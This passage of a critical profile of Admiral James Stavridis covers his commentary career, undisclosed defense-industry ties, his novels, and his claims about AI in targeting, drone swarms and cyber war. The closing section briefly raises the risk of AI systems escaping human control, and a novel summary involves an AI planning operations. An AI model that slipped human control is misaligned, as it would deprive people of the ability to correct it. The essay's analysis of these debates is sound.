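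The same filing lists seven earlier boards. He joined the first, at the engineering firm Michael Baker International, in June 2013, before he started at Fletcher. The others included a Canadian satellite company, a water utility and PreVeil, which sells encrypted email. He left all seven between 2022 and 2024.

### On the air and in print

NBC hired Stavridis in August 2016 as its chief international security and diplomacy analyst, according to NBCUniversal News Group's *Admiral James Stavridis joins NBC News and MSNBC*. In *Some Personal News*, written when he left for CNN in early 2025, he counted more than 1,200 appearances on NBC's channels, or nearly three a week. His title at CNN is senior military analyst, and he also writes a weekly column for Bloomberg Opinion. *The Admiral's March 2025 Commentary and Media Appearances* (2025), on his website, lists at least 16 CNN appearances and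 four columns for that month.

**Russia and Ukraine.** His views on Russia have hardened. His first column for Time, in August 2016, was about a "grand bargain" with Moscow. In February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote that Western "cyber appeasement" had helped give Vladimir Putin a green light, and he called for more aggressive responses to Russian cyberattacks. That November, Russia sanctioned him and some 200 other Americans for supporting Ukraine. According to his website's biography, *Admiral Jim Stavridis, USN (Ret)*, he is proud of being on the sanctions list.

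Stavridis has supported Ukraine, but one of his March 2025 columns suggests that he expected the country to give up land for peace. The column was titled "Want to End the Ukrainian Conflict? Look at Finland's 'Winter War'". Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 and 1940, lost about a tenth of its territory and stayed independent.

In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump renewed his call for the United States to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Stavridis said it was "not a crazy idea" and called the island "a strategic goldmine for the United States". Denmark is a founding member of NATO, and its pilots had flown strike missions in Libya under his command.

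Two months later, on 5 March, he published "Europe Is Getting Ready for the End of NATO". Trump had just quarreled with Ukraine's president in the Oval Office and suspended American military aid, and Washington was also cutting off intelligence. Stavridis then wrote a column arguing that Ukraine needed American intelligence even more than American weapons. He had seen the European allies rely on the United States in a similar way in Libya.

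Wanting Greenland is compatible with supporting NATO if Denmark and the Greenlanders agree to a deal. But the Greenland remark was about the island's value, and the harder question was how much harm pressing an ally for it would do. By the spring of 2026, Stavridis was writing about how European allies could help in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Such help depends on goodwill, which a quarrel over an ally's territory reduces.

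**Iran.** The Hormuz column appeared during the American war with Iran. In February 2024, when Iran-backed militias were attacking the roughly 3,000 American troops in Iraq and Syria, Stavridis had said on NBC that the Biden administration would have to consider strikes in Iran if the attacks continued. He also opposed withdrawing the troops. A month into the 2026 war, he said, "It's not going well, in my view," as quoted in PEU Report's *PEU Generals & Admirals Everywhere* (2026). The two positions make him hard to classify as a hawk or a dove, but they are compatible, since a limited strike in response to militia attacks is a much smaller undertaking than a war.

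### Who pays the analyst

Stavridis comments on defense and cyber security while taking pay from firms with a stake in both. Critics have complained about this at four of the outlets that carry his commentary.

Eli Clifton made the earliest complaint, in the week of the Clinton story. In *Stavridis*, an article for the website LobeLog, he pointed out that Stavridis chaired an advisory board at Northrop Grumman, a large weapons maker, and didn't mention it in his columns for Foreign Policy. In those columns, Stavridis had urged NATO members to spend more and recommended AWACS radar planes and the THAAD missile defense system. Stavridis replied that he had held the consulting job for about a year, on a two-person board with no executive authority. He said the systems he praised came from Northrop's competitors, Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

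The reply is only half right. Boeing and Lockheed were the main contractors, but Northrop made the AWACS radar and had a $577 million contract for a command system that links missile defenses, including THAAD. Clifton's list is also flawed, because one of the columns, which urged France not to cut its defense budget, dates from February 2014, well before Stavridis says he began consulting. Foreign Policy's executive editor, Benjamin Pauker, said he hadn't known about the Northrop role, but he thought it a "pretty thin argument" that Stavridis was trying to win the company business. Stavridis gave up the position later that year after the criticism, according to the newsletter Intelligence Online.

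The same reporter returned to the subject in *Bloomberg didn't disclose potential conflicts in defense columns* (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). In his Bloomberg columns, Stavridis had called for a separate military cyber force and more spending on cyber defense. His Bloomberg biography named Carlyle but left out Fortinet and Shield Capital, a venture firm he advised that invests in cyber security and artificial intelligence for national security customers. After the reporter's inquiry, Bloomberg added his board and advisory roles to the biography and put an editor's note on the relevant columns, but did not say which columns related to which companies. Stavridis didn't respond to the reporter. Shield Capital now lists him as an emeritus adviser.

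The Intercept's *NBC Rejects Trump Voice but Embraces War Party* (2024) criticized NBC for never telling viewers about Stavridis's work for Carlyle, even as he called on air for a US-led intervention in Haiti. Neither he nor the network commented. The criticism is fair, but the article doesn't identify any Carlyle company that stood to gain from troops in Haiti, and Stavridis had been arguing for American help there since he ran Southern Command.

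None of these critics shows that he changed an opinion for money. He was warning about European defense cuts in 2012, while still in uniform and before any company paid him, which suggests that money didn't change his view on defense budgets. That answers a charge of corruption, but not the question of whether viewers should know about his financial interests. Someone can hold a view sincerely and still be slow to give it up when his income depends on it, and viewers can't take an interest into account if they don't know about it.

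PEU Report, an anonymous blog hostile to private equity, noted that CNN's Michael Smerconish interviewed Stavridis about Iran week after week in March and early April 2026 without mentioning Carlyle. The Japan Times mentioned Carlyle when it ran his Hormuz column. During those weeks Carlyle was preparing a new defense fund, and on 27 May it launched a unit to invest in the sector. Binnie (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Carlyle CEO sees market for defense investments as 'unlimited'*, that Carlyle's chief executive, Harvey Schwartz, called the market "unlimited". In a statement for the launch, carried by Blue Vault Partners (2026), Stavridis said that world tensions and rising military budgets were creating a "multi-decade investment opportunity".

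Carlyle was seeking up to $3 billion for the new fund, according to *Carlyle strikes first deal in new defense push* (Angelo, 2026). In July it made the fund's first purchase, Secturion Systems, whose customers include the US Navy.

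## His books and what he argues about war and artificial intelligence

Stavridis's early books are manuals. He helped write new editions of *Watch Officer's Guide*, *Division Officer's Guide* and *Command at Sea*, which the Naval Institute Press publishes for officers about to stand their first watch or take command of their first ship. After he retired, he turned to history and leadership for general readers. *Sea Power* (2017) covers the world's oceans one at a time and mixes their history with his memories of sailing them. *To Risk It All* (2022) is about nine people in the US Navy who made decisions under extreme pressure, from John Paul Jones in 1779 to Captain Brett Crozier, who lost command of an aircraft carrier in 2020 after pleading for help with a Covid-19 outbreak aboard. His case for military AI also concerns commanders who have little time and bad information.

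He published his first novel at 66. Two of his five novels are historical, and he wrote them alone. *The Restless Wave* came out in October 2024 and *The Turning Tide* in November 2026. They follow a young naval officer through the war against Japan, and the second covers the period from Leyte Gulf to the atomic bomb.

### Three novels about disasters to come

The other three form a trilogy he wrote with Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine who also studied at Fletcher. The two plan each chapter together, Ackerman usually writes the first draft, and Stavridis adds to it.

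*2034* (2021) is about a war between the United States and China, in which a clash in the South China Sea grows into a nuclear exchange after Chinese cyberattacks cripple American ships. *2054* (2024) is about AI and civil conflict in the United States. In *2084* (2026), climate change has made life near the equator almost impossible, and an alliance that includes Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil attacks the United States.

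AI matters most in the plot of *2054*. Ángel Castro, a president planning a fourth term, dies of what looks like a heart attack. Someone may have killed him by editing his genes from a distance, using a breakthrough that merges AI with biology. Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near* describes the two parties that fight over his death: the Dreamers, who backed Castro, and the Truthers, who combine the extremes of today's Republicans and Democrats. Several governments also race to control the technology. Stavridis and Ackerman took the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a "singularity" in which human and machine intelligence would merge.

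They call the trilogy cautionary fiction, meaning that it shows a future disaster so that readers will try to prevent it. In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), a recorded talk, Stavridis named as models Cold War stories such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*. He strongly objected to comparisons with Clancy, though, because Clancy's heroes always win, whereas both countries lose in *2034*. He also chose fiction to reach more readers. He said a policy book might find a thousand, and he put the readership of *2034* at 300,000 or 400,000.

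Reviewers from the national security world liked the novels. In *BOOK REVIEW: 2054: A Novel*, for The Cipher Brief, General Joseph Votel praised the book as an allegory about the country's future. Votel had known Stavridis since the Southern Command years and had hosted both authors to discuss *2034*. A review for the same site by former CIA officer Joe Zacks, *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, gave *2084* the top rating of four trench coats. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly, in its review *2084* (2026), called the novel "equal parts haunting and entertaining".

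A harsher reader on Goodreads thought *2034* wasn't much as fiction but recommended it for its picture of how a war with China might go, and told people to skip *2054*. That judgment is plausible, because an admiral's knowledge of how a fleet could lose is a good reason to read a novel about a naval war but helps less with one about gene editing and party politics.

The books are harder to judge as forecasts. *2034* refers to a one-term President Pence, which was out of date within a few years. When Publishers Weekly asked about this, Stavridis replied that the strategic themes had held up well and that readers would forgive some small details for being wrong. But the themes that held up, such as rivalry with China and the rise of India, were common predictions in 2021. Stavridis also insists that the books are warnings rather than predictions. If so, growing tension with China doesn't count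 for much in favor of *2034*, because peace would not count against it.

### The Vincennes and the AI adviser

Stavridis is more hopeful about AI in his columns than in his novels. In *Ukraine War May Become a Proving Ground for AI*, a 2023 Bloomberg column, he predicted that AI would advise commanders at every level, find the weak points in an enemy's supply lines, and keep equipment running by spotting faults early. His main example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He wrote that an AI adviser that compared the radar picture with a vast number of similar cases "almost certainly would have identified a civilian aircraft". He knew the equipment because he had been operations officer of the Valley Forge, a cruiser of the same class.

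The official investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that summer, partly supports him. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, on its normal route, and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending toward them and that they had picked up a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort what their instruments showed. Captain Will Rogers had only minutes to decide, and he ordered the missiles fired.

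The computer correctly showed in 1988 that the plane was climbing, but that didn't save anyone. Software that warned the crew when a sailor reported a climbing plane as descending might well have saved the flight, and it could have been fairly simple. One of Fogarty's suggestions was to have the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

An AI adviser would also have helped only if the crew believed it. John Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, asks whether sailors will trust such a system enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. The Vincennes crew failed to heed correct information from a machine, but trusting a machine too much is just as dangerous at sea. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, relayed a CNN report that American forces in the Middle East had prepared that spring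 to intercept a Chinese vessel because an AI chatbot had misidentified materials on board. CNN's source said the incident "almost started a war".

### Choosing targets in Libya and Iran

Stavridis made a similar claim about Libya in the 2023 column, writing that NATO, under his command, had struggled to avoid civilian deaths and to choose the best targets, and that AI could easily have helped with both. This account is franker than his 2012 article with Ivo Daalder.

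The American war with Iran in 2026 gives an example of such help. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, then suggests targets and the units best placed to hit them. In late 2024 the developers merged it with Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic. Officers could then ask for lists of targets ranked by importance and get new lists within minutes of a strike. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

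On the first day of the war, 28 February, a missile struck a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to a preliminary military assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school.

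Nobody has established that AI caused the strike. Klare mentions an AI-generated target list in his summary of that assessment, but he says AI's role is unclear and human error is the most likely cause. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), written a month after the strike, found no confirmation that planners had used AI for it.

Still, Minab shows a weakness in Stavridis's argument, even if AI was not involved there. Software can catch errors like the one on the Vincennes, where people misread correct data. But the data at Minab were out of date, and a program using the same map could easily have chosen the same building. AI might have helped by comparing the map with recent satellite pictures, but only if someone had set it that task. And an officer reviewing hundreds of targets has little time to check how old a map is.

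Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the war, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That is reassuring only if they have time to question the machine's recommendations. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw the office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, worries less about killer drones than about generals trusting their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Stavridis may yet be right that AI can sharply reduce civilian deaths, but the evidence from Iran doesn't show it.

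### Cyber war and NATO

In the same 2023 column, Stavridis wrote that AI's usefulness in cyberattacks might be its most dangerous feature. He returned to the subject in *Ukraine War Has NATO Lagging on the Other Big Threat*, published for NATO's 75th anniversary summit in July 2024. He wrote that the alliance had no equivalent of US Cyber Command and that its members were reluctant to share their best tools for fear of leaks. He called its cyber defense center in Tallinn, Estonia, "essentially a paperwork and policy center". He recalled planting a ceremonial tree outside the center as SACEUR and thinking that NATO's cyber forces had better grow faster than the tree.

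He thought NATO was also falling behind Russia on AI, because Russia was learning in a real war while the alliance ran tests. NATO has since made progress on AI by buying a version of Maven in 2025. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* profiles the colonel who now directs the alliance's Task Force Maven. The purchase does not address the complaint that members don't share their secret cyber weapons, and persuading 32 governments to do so is harder than buying software.

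The 2024 column also warned about Russian propaganda made with AI, including fake videos. A year earlier, he had suggested that Ukraine could use similar methods to deepen Russians' sense of a failing war, with "a flood of AI-generated fake images, false stories and shadow operations". Such fakes also spread beyond the enemy, even if lying to an invader can be defended, and *2054* is about a country that nearly destroys itself because people can't agree on what is true.

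In June 2026 he renewed his call for a separate American Cyber Force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had just proposed one and estimated that it would need about 30,000 people and an initial budget of around $10 billion. In his column *The Pentagon Needs to Create the Green Berets of Tech* (2026), Stavridis wrote that about half as many people would be enough, at least at first, largely because of advances in AI. He wanted the force to pay well and hire only officers. He based the lower number on his own experience and gave no calculation. The note under the column lists his seat on Fortinet's board but not his job at Carlyle, which had launched its defense investment unit two weeks earlier. Both interests are relevant because a smaller force that relied more on AI would presumably buy more software.

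### One carrier or 650,000 drones

Stavridis has long thought that the Pentagon spends too much on big ships and planes. In *Navy's latest task force sailing without onboard crew*, a column about a unit in Bahrain that operates unmanned craft, he complained that cyber, AI and unmanned systems together got less than $20 billion of a budget of roughly $700 billion. In January 2026, after President Trump announced a new class of battleships, Stavridis called the last American battleships beautiful and "utterly obsolete" in *Trump's big, beautiful battleship is a sitting duck*.

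He and Ackerman made this argument most fully in *Drone Swarms Are About to Change the Balance of Military Power*, an essay for The Wall Street Journal in early 2024. The carrier USS Gerald R. Ford cost $13 billion, enough to buy about 650,000 Iranian Shahed drones at around $20,000 each. A drone of this kind had just killed three American soldiers in Jordan. They wrote that only a few hits could cripple the carrier and perhaps sink it.

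They conceded that existing defenses would probably stop a few dozen drones, but they worried about swarms, in which many drones coordinate by software instead of each needing a person to steer it. Their argument is based on the OODA loop, an idea from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A fighter observes what is happening, orients himself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. Then he starts again, because his action has changed the situation. Boyd thought whoever got through the loop faster would win, since the slower side would always be reacting to something that had already changed.

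Suppose 100 drones arrive at a ship over five minutes. If the crew needs 20 seconds to deal with each one, it can handle 15, and the other 85 get past. Ackerman and Stavridis concluded that a swarm could overwhelm any defense that people direct, and that future battles would pit one side's AI against the other's.

The 650,000 figure is striking but leaves out most of what makes attacking a carrier hard:

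- **Finding the ship.** A basic Shahed flies at about 185 kilometers an hour to coordinates that someone enters before launch. From 1,000 kilometers away it needs more than five hours, and in that time a carrier can move about 300 kilometers. An attacker would have to pay for satellites, better sensors and radio links as well as drones.
- **Launching the drones.** A country that could launch 1,000 a day would need nearly two years to use them all. Only those that arrive together can swamp the defenses.
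- **Doing enough damage.** Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Next Pearl Harbor* judges that medium-sized drones would be unlikely to sink 9,000-ton warships in port, though they could destroy the radars and leave the ships almost blind. The Ford is more than ten times as heavy.
- **Cheaper defenses.** Ukraine has shot down Shaheds with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Ships can also use guns and jamming.

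The third point also supports Stavridis's argument, since a carrier that can't use its sensors or launch aircraft is useless for the rest of the battle. But he could have made a better comparison, between the cost of drones and the cost of the missiles used against them. The US Navy has shot down cheap drones with missiles that cost roughly $2 million each, as much as 100 Shaheds. A defender can run out of money or missiles without losing a ship.

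The defenders can speed up their decision loops too, because they don't have to rely on human reflexes. Aegis has had an automatic mode since the 1980s, and the Phalanx gun on many warships can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

Events since 2024 support the general idea more than the arithmetic. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the retired frigate USS Simpson had become the first American warship sunk by an autonomous system. This happened in an exercise, with no crew to defend the ship. In the essay's best combat example, Ukrainian sea drones sank the Russian warship Ivanovets, but people steered the drones by remote control.

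*2084* seems to contradict the essay. In the novel, one side relies on an AI called Beginner's Mind to plan its operations, and at the crucial moment an Indonesian commodore improves the plan because he understands how the enemy will read it. In the essay, people are in danger of becoming the weakest link. Both can be true, since shooting down a drone takes seconds and planning a deception takes hours, but Stavridis hasn't said which decisions he would leave to people and which to AI.

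### Who approves the strike

If the faster side wins, a rule that a person must approve each lethal strike, known as keeping a "human in the loop", becomes a handicap. Ackerman and Stavridis wrote that the United States had insisted on such a rule, and they asked whether its adversaries would show similar restraint or drop the human to gain an edge. They did not say what the United States should do if its adversaries dropped the human.

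They also overstated the American rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets.

That difference became a public fight in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it would use them only lawfully but would accept no further limits from a company. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and that the military kept using them in the war with Iran in the meantime. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took the decision as a clear sign that the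 Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. By refusing Anthropic's conditions, the Pentagon kept the option of building fully autonomous weapons, though that isn't the same as deciding to build them.

Stavridis had asked whether other countries would show restraint, but he seems to have written nothing about his own government's refusal to promise it. His website lists 23 Bloomberg columns for March to July and October 2026. Most are about Iran, NATO and shipping. Judging by their titles, only the one on the Cyber Force is mainly about technology. According to *The Admiral's March 2026 Commentary and Media Appearances*, he discussed the school strike on air on 9 March, but none of that month's titles mentions AI or Anthropic.

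He has also said little about AI systems escaping human control. When he warns about AI, he usually means that Russia, China or a terrorist group will use it effectively. *2054* comes closest to addressing loss of control, but even there much of the danger comes from governments racing one another for the technology. In the Carnegie Council talk he compared AI to the printing press, electricity and nuclear power, which all did harm as well as good. "We have got to steer it as best we can," he said, adding that it could be quite dangerous if people didn't. In making this comparison, he takes for granted that AI will go where people steer it, which was never a concern with the printing press.
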